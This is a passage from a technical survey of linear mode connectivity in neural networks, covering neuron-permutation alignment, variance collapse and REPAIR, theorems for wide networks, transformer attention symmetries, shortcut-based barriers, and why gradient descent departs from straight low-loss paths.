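Even after alignment, averaging weakens the signals inside a network. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues studied this problem, which they call variance collapse, in *REPAIR*. Take a neuron in the first layer whose signals before the nonlinearity, X₁ and X₂, have the same variance in the two networks and correlation ρ. At the midpoint the signal is their average, and its variance is

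Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2 · Var(X₁)

Perfectly matched neurons have a correlation of ρ = 1, and averaging them loses no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that aligned neurons typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging them leaves about 70% of the variance. If every layer lost 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements showed the same trend. In an averaged MLP with 35 layers, the variance fell almost to zero by the final layer, where the activations were nearly the same for every input.

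The repair rescales and shifts each neuron's signal in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation match values interpolated between the two endpoints. If the endpoints' signals have a correlation of 0.4, a first-layer signal at the midpoint has to be scaled up by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2.

For aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the repair cut the error barrier from 76 percentage points to 20. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the barrier by 90%, to 1.5 points. These reduced barriers were measured along the corrected path. In a network without batch normalization, building the correction into the weights moves them off the straight line, so the loss on the line itself may still be high even when the barrier after repair is low.

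### What alignment achieved in 2022

*Git Re-Basin* gave the conjecture its first strong support beyond small networks. Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between aligned MLPs on MNIST and reported the first barrier-free straight path between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. These ResNets had 32 times the usual number of channels per layer and used layer normalization instead of the standard batch normalization. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%, and the averaged network reached 51% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for an earlier matching method.

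Ainsworth and colleagues also listed cases where alignment did not connect the networks. It failed for networks of ordinary width, networks early in training, and VGGs on MNIST. It also failed for MNIST MLPs trained with SGD at too low a learning rate or with Adam at too high a rate, and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture with few permutation symmetries.

A search can fail even when a suitable order of neurons exists, and there is good evidence that one does exist for networks early in training. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, matched two networks after training and applied the same reordering to their initial weights. This connected the untrained networks too. Sharma and colleagues later found that weight matching could not align VGG-16s before about epoch 80. An order computed at the end of training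 worked at nearly every epoch, so the early failure came largely from the search.

Narrow networks are a more difficult case. Benzing and colleagues found no permutation that removed the barrier between them and suggested that the solutions may be genuinely different. Here too, the search could have missed a permutation that works, because a network of realistic size has too many to check.

*Git Re-Basin* also includes two networks that no permutation of neurons can connect by a low-loss straight path. Both have two hidden layers of two neurons and compute −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂). They label a point positive when this value is at least zero, which happens when x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B tests them in the opposite order.

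The neurons of B can be reordered in only four ways. If its first layer keeps its order, the first-layer weights of A and B cancel at the midpoint, and the averaged network's output does not depend on its input. If the two neurons in that layer swap places, every first-layer neuron at the midpoint depends only on x₁ − x₂, which is not enough to test both conditions. Reordering the second layer cannot restore the missing information in either case.

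Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the example does not contradict a conjecture about SGD solutions. But it does show that permutations cannot connect all good solutions of a given architecture, so any general explanation has to involve the solutions that training tends to find.

### One order for several networks

Aligning networks in pairs does not show that they all fit into one low-loss region. The best order for matching B to A may differ from the best order for matching B to C. Sharma and colleagues distinguish three versions of the claim:

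- **Weak connectivity:** every pair has a suitable reordering, which may be different for each pair.
- **Simultaneous weak connectivity:** a single reordering connects two whole sequences of networks step by step, such as the checkpoints of two training runs.
- **Strong connectivity:** every network has one fixed reordering, and all the reordered networks are connected to one another.

They found good evidence for the simultaneous version. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the error barrier between independently trained networks was about 70 percentage points. A single reordering, computed at the end of training, reduced it to 3 to 8 points throughout training. The same reordering also aligned siblings of the two networks if they split after about epoch 5, which is also when siblings of the same parent became linearly connected.

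Reordering also worked for pruned networks. Sharma and colleagues took the pattern of weights that pruning had kept in one network, reordered it to match a second network, and used it to prune that network. The second network kept its full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights.

To test the strong version, they trained three networks, A, B and C. They aligned A and B separately to C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned A directly to B. This suggests that strong connectivity might hold in very wide networks, but doesn't establish it at the widths they tested.

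### Theorems for wide networks

Width could help because a larger collection of neurons is easier to pair up. Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, turned this idea into a theorem about trained networks. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Two such networks, A and B, start from independent draws of the same weight distribution and train separately with SGD for the same time. For any error tolerance and any probability of failure, the theorem gives a minimum width. Above that width, if the step size is small enough for the width, B's neurons can be reordered, except with at most the chosen probability of failure, so that every network on the straight path between A and B has nearly the same output as the matching interpolation of their outputs, for almost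 every input. With squared-error loss, the barrier is no larger than the chosen tolerance.

The proof treats the neurons of a very wide network as nearly independent samples from one distribution. This distribution changes during training in the same way in both runs, so the two networks' neurons are two large samples from the same distribution and can be paired so that each neuron is close to its partner. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, gives a bound on the distance between partners.

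The main version of the theorem assumes bounded data, bounded and independent initial weights, and a smooth enough problem. It also requires a bounded nonlinearity, such as the sigmoid, and so excludes ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues describe a way to relax this condition. The theorem relies on the small steps to keep the neurons close to independent.

For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues' proof requires the neurons' weights to be independent, as they are at initialization. The required width also grows extremely fast with depth. To reach an error tolerance ε, each layer needs about (1/ε)ᵐ neurons, where m is the width required of the previous layer. Ignoring constants, five inputs and a tolerance of 0.5 would require 32 neurons in the first hidden layer and more than four billion in the second. They also proved that no better rate is possible for neurons drawn independently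 from a spread-out distribution, because random vectors in many dimensions are hard to pair closely.

Practical networks do well at far smaller widths, so training must produce weights that are easier to match than random ones. The neurons' weights may concentrate near a lower-dimensional space, which would greatly reduce the required width. In experiments on MNIST, Ferbach and colleagues found that barriers tended to be lower when this space had fewer dimensions, though the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate and with Adam.

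Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied how the barrier changes with width in networks with one hidden ReLU layer, where a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. As the student's width m increases, the barrier after permutation falls, rises to a peak, and falls again (a pattern called double descent). For large m, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves it.

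This rate does not worsen as the number of inputs d grows. For random networks with one hidden layer, Entezari and colleagues had proved a bound that shrinks only as m^(−1/(2d+4)), so with ten inputs, halving it would take about 17 million times as many neurons. The two results cover different settings, but the newer one is much closer to what happens at practical widths.

### Wide networks without any reordering

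If wide networks are connected only because they offer more orders to choose from, then leaving out the reordering should bring the barrier back. Ito, Yamada and colleagues tested this in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* and found that it largely did not. They averaged independently trained networks as they were, and the accuracy of the result rose steadily with width. At the largest widths, the accuracy barriers at the midpoint, in percentage points, were:

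| Network and data | Times standard width | No reordering | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

These are averages over a few merges whose results varied widely, so they do not show that matching does harm. But reordering was clearly not necessary for high accuracy. Even shuffling the neurons at random before averaging left the accuracy high, as the literal form of the conjecture implies.

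The result is weaker for the loss than for accuracy. Ito and colleagues explain the high accuracy by proposing that the two networks stay nearly separate inside their average. Each network's weights respond strongly to its own signals and hardly at all to the other's. Each layer of the midpoint network therefore carries both sets of signals, but at half the strength of the layer before. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes a different pattern for siblings and aligned networks, whose features are averaged at each layer without being weakened.

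After L layers, the output is the average of the two networks' outputs, divided by 2^(L−1). The division doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy is high, but it lowers the network's confidence. With four layers, a gap of 8 between the scores of two classes shrinks to 1, and the probability of the top class drops from 99.97% to 73%.

Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a constant, fitted on 20% of the test set, and measured the loss on the rest. With this calibration, the loss barrier approached zero as width increased, but without it the test loss at the midpoint stayed well above that of the endpoints. So these networks are linearly connected in accuracy, but the loss that SGD minimizes still has a barrier by the usual definition.

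Width alone was also not enough to ensure connectivity. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the two networks lost both their separation and their connectivity. They attribute this to the rank of the weight matrices. With strong weight decay, each network uses only a few directions in a wide layer, leaving the others free for the other network's signals.

### Symmetries of attention

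Reordering neurons covers only some of the symmetries of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers determine how much each token, or piece of text, draws on the others. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and reordering the heads does not change the result. Each head also has a continuous symmetry, because it computes its attention scores from the matrix product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q on the right by any invertible matrix A, and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, leaves this product and the scores unchanged. The matrices that carry information out of the head have a similar symmetry.

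When each of these matrices is a single number, there is the same barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as in the two-weight example, and reordering heads cannot remove it.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, showed that the symmetries depend on how a transformer represents word order. Older models add a position signal to the input, which leaves all the symmetries intact. Many recent models use rotary encoding, which inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between two tokens. Only matrices that commute with every such rotation still cancel out. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the freedom in W_Q and W_K from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64.

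Tran and colleagues proved that, except at exceptional weights, the attention layer has no other symmetries, and they built an alignment method that uses the ones it has. In their experiments, whether aligned transformers were linearly connected depended strongly on the position encoding. A barrier that remains after matching only the neurons of two transformers is therefore poor evidence that they have learned different functions.

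### Neurons with a fixed identity

Researchers can try to make every run use the same neuron order from the start, instead of aligning networks after training. One method fixes some randomly chosen weights at constant values shared by all runs. Neurons in the same layer then have different fixed weights, so swapping them changes the network's function. Some such designs produced networks that were linearly connected without alignment, but others did not.

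Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, attribute the difference to whether neurons are identifiable, meaning that the same feature ends up in the same neuron in every run. Formally breaking the symmetry is not enough to make neurons identifiable, because the inputs to a layer usually vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs. A neuron that cannot use one pixel may recover the same information from neighbouring pixels.

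According to Bürgin and colleagues, the important factor is how large a neuron's weights must be to compute a given feature. Suppose a layer has four inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 carry one signal, with input 2 always one tenth of input 1. Inputs 3 and 4 carry a second signal, with input 4 always one tenth of input 3. One neuron can use only inputs 1 and 4, and another only inputs 2 and 3. Both can detect either signal, but the first neuron needs a weight of 1 for the first signal and 10 for the second, while the other needs 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Training that favours small weights will therefore tend to assign each signal to the same neuron every time. If inputs 1 and 2 were equal, and inputs 3 and 4 were too, both neurons would need the same weights, and the assignment would again depend on the random start.

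The analysis considers one layer at a time and assumes that the layer's inputs lie in a flat subspace. It also gives conditions under which such layers can be merged along a low-loss straight path without alignment.

### What remains of the conjecture

The pairwise form of the conjecture is well supported for wide image classifiers on small datasets, and it has been proved for networks with one hidden layer trained with small steps. It is unresolved for networks of ordinary width, because the searches leave barriers and cannot show whether a better order exists. The stronger claim, that all SGD solutions fit into one convex region after each is reordered once, is supported only by the trend with width. The results of Ito and colleagues also weaken the original explanation, because averaging very wide networks can preserve accuracy even when similar neurons are not matched. Transformers need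 a broader conjecture that includes the continuous symmetries of attention.

None of this shows that SGD could travel between the two original networks, because alignment replaces one of them with a reordered copy. If there is no barrier between A and a reordered B, there is also none between the original B and a correspondingly reordered A. A low-loss line from B may therefore lead to a network that computes the same function as A, but the barrier between B and A itself is unchanged. In the two-neuron example, the line between A and B still passes through the zero function. Researchers reorder the neurons all at once after training, without any gradient steps.

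## Why the loss can stay low along the whole straight path

Two networks can have a low-loss straight path between them if they share the start of training or if their neurons are aligned. Explanations for this are based on the shape of the loss surface, the features inside the networks, or the cues in the data that the networks rely on.

### Convexity and low-loss hulls

The simplest explanation is that both solutions lie in a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and that the loss is convex on that set. The barrier between the two solutions is then zero by the definition of convexity.

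A weaker second premise, that the loss stays below a small value ε throughout the convex set, is nearly as useful. The loss then also stays below ε along the straight path, so the barrier is at most ε, even if the loss rises and falls inside the set.

*On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, a 2022 study reprinted in full in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), looked for such sets. It trained many siblings from the same parent, rather than just two, and sampled weighted averages of all of them. These averages fill the convex hull of the siblings, the smallest convex set that contains them. When the split came late enough, almost every sampled point had a lower training loss than the nearest sibling. Random changes to a sibling's weights almost always raised the loss. This held for several classifiers on CIFAR-10 and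 for a network trained on a regression task.

The distance between siblings was of the same order as the distance each had travelled in training, so the hulls were not tiny. They also had the maximum number of dimensions, which is P − 1 for a hull with P corners, even in an experiment with more than 300 copies of LeNet.

This is good evidence that the set of low-loss points is convex, but not that the loss itself is convex. Suppose the loss along a line is 1 at both ends, 0 at one quarter and three quarters of the way, and 0.8 in the middle. Every point between the ends has a lower loss than the ends, so the barrier between the ends is zero, but the barrier between the two low points is 0.8. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, defined the convexity gap to catch such cases. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line, which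 here is 0.8. They also plotted the loss on planes through three networks and found a raised area in the middle even when each pair was well connected, so low loss on every edge of a triangle doesn't guarantee low loss inside it.

Yunis also describes two direct checks of convexity during training. In the first, the Hessian nearly always had some negative eigenvalues, but they were small compared with the largest positive one. In the second, which compared two possible SGD updates from the same point, the loss was nearly always convex on the line between them. Neither measure changed noticeably at the point after which siblings ended up in a common hull. The loss surface looked almost as convex at the start of training, when a split still leads to a barrier, as it did later.

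Local convexity is therefore a poor explanation for the change. Two single updates from one point are very close together, while finished siblings are far apart, so the second check is weak evidence about the surface between finished siblings. Yunis also doubts that training enters a convex basin and stays there, because earlier work found large rises in training loss on lines from early points of a training run to its end.

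More recently, Lanzillotta and Hofmann constructed large convex sets of weights around single networks. Within these sets, which they call "flat oceans", a network's outputs for a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. The simplest kind exists because the inputs to a layer usually do not span every possible direction, so adding a matrix that maps all of them to zero changes the layer's weights but not its outputs. In ReLU networks, a neuron's incoming weights can also change in ways that would matter only for examples on which the neuron is switched off.

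In small MNIST networks that had fitted their training data, between 16% and 64% of the directions in the second and third layers' weight spaces belonged to such invariant sets when only one layer changed at a time. In one network, the weights could move about 300 times as far along a typical invariant direction as along a generic one before the outputs changed appreciably. If a sibling lay in the same flat region, the training loss would be almost constant on the line between the two networks, but a flat region around one network does not necessarily contain the other.

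### Ridges between siblings

In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) compare training to descending a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Copies of a network that separate on top of a high ridge may go down opposite sides of it, but copies that separate lower down are already on the same side of the high ridges, so only a small ridge can come between them.

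If this is right, a barrier should appear during training, not just at the end, and it should be lower after a later split. Singh and colleagues tested both predictions by training ResNet-20 siblings on CIFAR-10 and measuring the error between them as training went on. After a split at initialization, a wide region of high error separated the siblings throughout training. After a split at epoch 1 or 2, the siblings descended together at first, but a lower ridge appeared between them within another 10 to 20 epochs and remained. After a split at epoch 15, there was only a small bump.

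Earlier splits also led to wider angles between the siblings' weight vectors, as the picture suggests. The direction from one sibling to the other settled sooner after early splits, which Singh and colleagues interpret as a sign that the siblings were on different sides of a ridge. This evidence is less clear, because the direction also settled sooner at a lower learning rate, where the angles were smaller. They count this as support too, but it means early settling cannot be a reliable sign of a high ridge.

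They also derived an estimate of the barrier's height. Let d = θB − θA, and let H_A and H_B be the Hessians at the two solutions. The gradient is zero at an exact minimum, so near each endpoint the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl. Extending both bowls along the line and averaging them with weights 1 − α and α gives

B(α) ≈ ½ α(1−α) dᵀ[αH_A + (1−α)H_B]d

The estimate is low when the solutions are close together, or when they differ mainly in directions where the loss is flat around both of them. For the ResNet-20 siblings, the estimate was roughly the right size, although the networks were far enough apart for the higher-order terms it leaves out to matter.

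A one-dimensional example from Singh and colleagues, the loss (θ² − 1)², shows how much those terms matter. Its minima are at −1 and 1, where the second derivative is 8. The formula gives a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1, because the two quadratic bowls keep getting steeper towards the middle, whereas the actual loss levels off there. The formula is therefore a rough guide to which pairs will have barriers, and a low estimate does not rule out a peak that the curvature at the two minima doesn't reveal.

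### Features that change almost linearly

The loss can also be convex along the path because of how the network's outputs change. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores that a network gives to the classes, but these scores depend on the weights in a complicated way. If moving any fraction of the way along the line moved every example's scores the same fraction of the way from one endpoint's scores to the other's, the loss would be convex along that line. The barrier would then be zero, whatever the loss surface looked like elsewhere.

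*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* extends this idea to the hidden layers. Write f_ℓ(θ) for the features that layer ℓ computes with weights θ. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every α, there is a positive number c such that

c · f_ℓ((1−α)θA + αθB) = (1−α)f_ℓ(θA) + αf_ℓ(θB)

In other words, averaging two networks' weights also averages their features, up to a scaling factor. When this holds exactly at the output layer and neither endpoint has an error rate above ε, no network on the straight path between them has an error rate above 2ε. If both endpoints classify an example correctly, the correct class has the highest averaged score, so the interpolated network can be wrong only where at least one endpoint is wrong. That happens on at most a fraction 2ε of the examples. The bound applies to error but not to loss, because rescaling the outputs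 can change the network's confidence.

Two conditions are enough to produce the property. To see why, suppose it already holds with c = 1 for the features entering a layer. Call these features H_A and H_B in the two networks, and the layer's weight matrices W_A and W_B. Before the nonlinearity, the interpolated network computes

[(1−α)W_A + αW_B][(1−α)H_A + αH_B] = (1−α)W_A H_A + αW_B H_B − α(1−α)(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B)

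The first two terms on the right are the desired average, and the last is the error. The error is zero if the difference between the weights, multiplied by the difference between the features, is zero. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* calls this condition commutativity. It can hold even when both the weights and the features differ.

The second condition is that ReLU acts like a linear function on the two networks' signals, so that averaging the signals before ReLU gives the same result as averaging them after it. The two-neuron networks for |x| don't meet this condition. For x = 1, the signals before ReLU are (1, −1) in one network and (−1, 1) in the reordered copy. Their average is (0, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but averaging after ReLU gives (½, ½).

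The commutativity condition also helps explain why alignment works. Weight matching shrinks one factor of the error term, W_A − W_B, and activation matching shrinks the other, H_A − H_B.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* tests the property by comparing the features of interpolated networks with averaged features at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. All the tests used image classifiers. The linearly connected pairs were sibling MLPs on MNIST, sibling VGG-16s and ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, sibling ResNet-50s on Tiny ImageNet, aligned MLPs, and very wide aligned ResNet-20s. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly all layers of these pairs, even though the endpoints' own features clearly differed. The error in commutativity for the connected pairs was also negligible compared with the differences in weights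 and features. The match between interpolated and averaged features was much worse in independently trained networks without alignment.

Layerwise linearity is sufficient for low error but not necessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* later averaged very wide networks without reordering their neurons. Accuracy stayed high, but the networks did not satisfy commutativity, because W_A H_B and W_B H_A nearly vanished while W_A H_A and W_B H_B did not.

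Ito and colleagues also proved that high similarity can arise without any learned structure. For two random Gaussian vectors in many dimensions, the sum of their ReLUs and the ReLU of their sum have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. High similarity in the ReLU condition is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds this level or a baseline from unconnected networks.

*BUMP* found that the linearity is only approximate in aligned ResNet-20s with 16 times the standard width. If averaging the weights gave the average of the networks' scores, up to a positive factor, the two methods would be equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, however, the best weight average reached 95.2% accuracy and the best score average reached 95.8%, compared with about 95.0% for the endpoints. Near an endpoint, the two methods also changed the scores in substantially different directions. Comparing total features can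 miss this difference because, close to network A, both vectors consist mostly of A's own features.

In *BUMP*, moving a trained network a tenth of the way towards a second one raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving it the same distance in a random direction lowered accuracy by only 0.002 points.

These measurements don't explain how training produces nearly linear features. Yunis proposes an explanation based on singular vectors, the pairs of input and output directions along which a weight matrix acts. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each pair. During training, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and their directions settled early. Removing the weaker half of the directions from every layer except the last hardly changed the loss.

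Siblings that split after the strongest directions have settled would share those directions, which could keep the error term in the equation above small. In Yunis's experiments, siblings with no barrier between them shared a few top singular vectors. Networks with different early training shared neither these vectors nor a low-loss line, even when they trained on the same batches after the splitting step. These results make the proposal plausible, but the shared vectors and the low-loss line may both result from some other effect of shared training.

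### Shared mechanisms

Two networks can be equally accurate on ordinary data while relying on different features. One might identify a cow by its shape and the other by the grass behind it. Two studies, from 2022 and 2023, tested whether such differences appear as loss barriers on the straight path between the networks.

Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT fine-tuned to classify text. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the final classification layer. In one task, MNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another. It can often answer correctly by checking whether the sentences contain the same words. This shortcut fails for "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". The diagnostic dataset HANS contains many such pairs.

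Juneja and colleagues chose the five copies that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. Straight paths between copies in the same group had low loss on ordinary MNLI data. Paths from one group to the other crossed large barriers, although neither the training nor the barrier measurements used HANS. When they grouped many copies by convexity gap, the groups predicted performance on HANS much better than sharpness did. They found similar groups on QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, and rare outliers on a grammar task.

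Members of the larger MNLI group were less likely to rely on shared words but more likely to rely on another shortcut, treating any grammatical unit of the first sentence as following from it. The groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary data, and the distance between weights separated the copies about as well as the convexity gap did. The barriers coincided with a difference in strategy, but the experiment cannot show that strategy caused them.

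In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) had more control because they planted the shortcut themselves. In one dataset, they added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct class. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the data leave both networks' performance unaffected. Moving the box to a random position, for example, harms a network that relies on it but not one that ignores it.

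The straight path between networks trained with and without the box crossed a loss barrier, and reordering neurons did not remove it, though simple curved paths connected the networks at low loss. Lubana and colleagues then took networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually remained linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box. At a large rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on the box. When the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training, a barrier appeared even at small rates. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the rest of the image, so fine-tuning had to change how they worked.

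This suggested a way to remove a shortcut deliberately. Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms. One raises the loss on the line back to the original network, and the other makes the average internal features of each class the same with and without the cue. The table compares its test accuracy, in percent, with that of ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, using 2,500 images without the box. In the last column, the box indicates one class but the image comes from another, so high accuracy means that the network follows the box.

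| Original training images with box | Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| 90% | Ordinary | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 90% | Connectivity-based | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

The new method nearly eliminated reliance on the box. But the second term directly trains the network to ignore the box, so this result does not show that creating a barrier is enough. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were important.

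They conjecture that if no low-loss line connects two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the networks must use different mechanisms. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and their larger experiments are consistent with it. The conjecture is hard to refute in practice because a search can miss a suitable neuron order. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align their copies of BERT, for example, the algorithm left every neuron in place.

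Two models can use different mechanisms and still be connected by a low-loss straight line. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ both always equal the target y, and a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input and (0, 1) only the second. Every point on the line between them has w₁ + w₂ = 1 and therefore zero loss, but randomizing x₁ would make the first model's predictions random without changing the second's. Lubana and colleagues point out this kind of case and argue that barriers are more likely when one mechanism is much simpler than the other, as when one model uses the box and the other uses the content of the photograph. A barrier that remains after a good alignment is therefore some evidence of different mechanisms, but a low-loss line does not establish that the mechanisms are the same.

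Connected networks can also differ on individual examples. In the hulls that Yunis studied, the set of training examples that every sibling classified correctly was much smaller than the siblings' average accuracy would suggest, unless the siblings fitted the data perfectly. This is partly because an error by any one network removes an example from the set. If 300 networks were each 99% accurate and made independent errors, all of them would be right on about 5% of the examples. The set shared by several hulls depends on even more networks, so it cannot be larger.

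Later work has used the conjectured link between barriers and mechanisms without testing it separately. *Exploring End-to-end Differentiable Neural Charged Particle Tracking* (2024) reports low loss on curved paths between networks that reconstruct particle tracks, but high loss on straight lines, which it interprets as a sign of low mechanistic similarity. There was no planted cue to reveal what each network used, so the result adds no independent support for the conjecture.

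### Sufficient conditions and correlations

Three of the conditions above guarantee a low barrier: a convex loss on a convex set that contains both solutions, a uniformly low loss on such a set, and outputs that change linearly along the line. Layerwise linearity up to a scaling factor guarantees low error but not low loss. Shared singular vectors and similar mechanisms correlate with connectivity. The ridge picture describes how barriers develop but does not predict which side of a ridge a given run will take. All of these explanations concern the points on a line between two trained networks, not the route an optimizer takes from one to the other. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that such a line does not strictly describe a typical SGD trajectory.

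## Why gradient descent need not follow a low-loss straight path

Even when a low-loss straight path connects two trained networks, SGD does not have to follow it. A low barrier shows only that the path exists, not that an optimizer could find it from local information (the loss and its derivatives at the current weights) or that SGD follows it during training.

Researchers measure a barrier by interpolating between two trained networks, but the second network does not exist yet while training runs. The gradient gives only the direction in which the loss falls fastest for a very small step, and this direction need not point towards any later solution.

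Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, constructed a function that has a falling straight path which is hard to find:

f(x, z) = −T(x, x, x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴

Here x is a vector, z is a single number, and T(x, x, x) is a sum of products of three coordinates of x with fixed coefficients. Minimizing f is NP-hard, yet if we start at x = 0 with a large enough z, f decreases all the way along the straight line to its minimum. The gradient at this starting point has no x component, because every term in x is of third order or higher. Gradient descent would therefore leave x at 0 and shrink z until it stopped at the origin, where f is above its minimum.

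Wang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a circular valley around a central hill, with the lowest point on one side of the ring. From the opposite side, the straight line to the minimum crosses the hill, but gradient descent follows the valley around to the minimum from almost any starting point. A loss that decreases along the straight line to the minimum is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for easy optimization.

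### A quadratic with one steep direction

A loss with two weights is enough to show why descent leaves a straight path:

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The minimum is at (0, 0), and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 100 along x and 1 along y. At the starting point (0.1, 1), the loss is 1. The loss is (1 − α)² at a fraction α of the way along the straight path to the minimum, so it decreases along the whole path.

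The gradient at the start is (10, 1), so the loss falls fastest along (−10, −1), which is almost entirely in x. The direction to the minimum is (−0.1, −1), which is almost entirely in y. The angle between these two directions has a cosine of 0.198, so it is about 79°.

Each gradient step multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With a step size of 0.005, these factors are 0.5 and 0.995. After ten steps, x has shrunk to about 0.0001 while y is still 0.951. Descent brings x close to zero first and then moves slowly along the y axis, taking more than 900 steps to bring y down to 0.01. The loss falls at every step, but descent does not follow the straight path.

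With a step size of 0.021, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so gradient descent overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further up the other side.

| Steps taken | Loss with step size 0.005 | Loss with step size 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 23 |

The behavior changes at a step size of 0.02, which is 2 divided by the sharpness. Both runs have the same starting point and the same straight path, so the shape of the path cannot explain why the loss rises in only one of them.

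In this example, a Newton step would go straight from (0.1, 1) to the minimum. The step, θ ← θ − H⁻¹∇L, accounts for curvature by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. But Yu and Morozov (2026) explain in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* that computing and inverting the Hessian is infeasible for large networks. Even for a LeNet with 266,000 weights, the matrix has about 71 billion entries.

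When the loss is not quadratic, the Newton step also aims only at the stationary point of a local approximation, not at a particular trained network. Yu and Morozov compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the Newton step from recent gradients, on four small MNIST networks. The quasi-Newton solutions had lower training loss than the SGD solutions, but were further apart and had higher barriers between them.

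### Steep gradients and slow progress in real networks

Neural networks show a similar split between steep and flat directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) reported that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the few directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. This suggested that learning might happen mostly in those directions too.

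Later experiments contradict that suggestion. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks were trained normally at first and then with only part of each SGD update. The training loss stopped falling when only the steepest directions were kept, but fell as in ordinary SGD when only those directions were removed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several workers train copies of a network separately and periodically average them.

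Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analysed this behaviour on quadratic losses. When the steep and flat eigenvalues differ enough, then for a range of step sizes, moving only in the steep directions raises the expected loss and moving only in the flat ones lowers it. The step of 0.021 in the two-weight example has the same effect. Its x component alone would raise the loss by 0.105, and its y component alone would lower it by 0.021.

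Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, measured how closely SGD's steps point towards the final weights. They trained each network twice, first to find the endpoint and then to compare each batch gradient with the direction to it. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the downhill direction and the direction to the endpoint was always positive but mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02, an angle of about 89°. Even with the best step size, a step with a cosine of 0.02 brings the weights only 0.02% closer to the endpoint.

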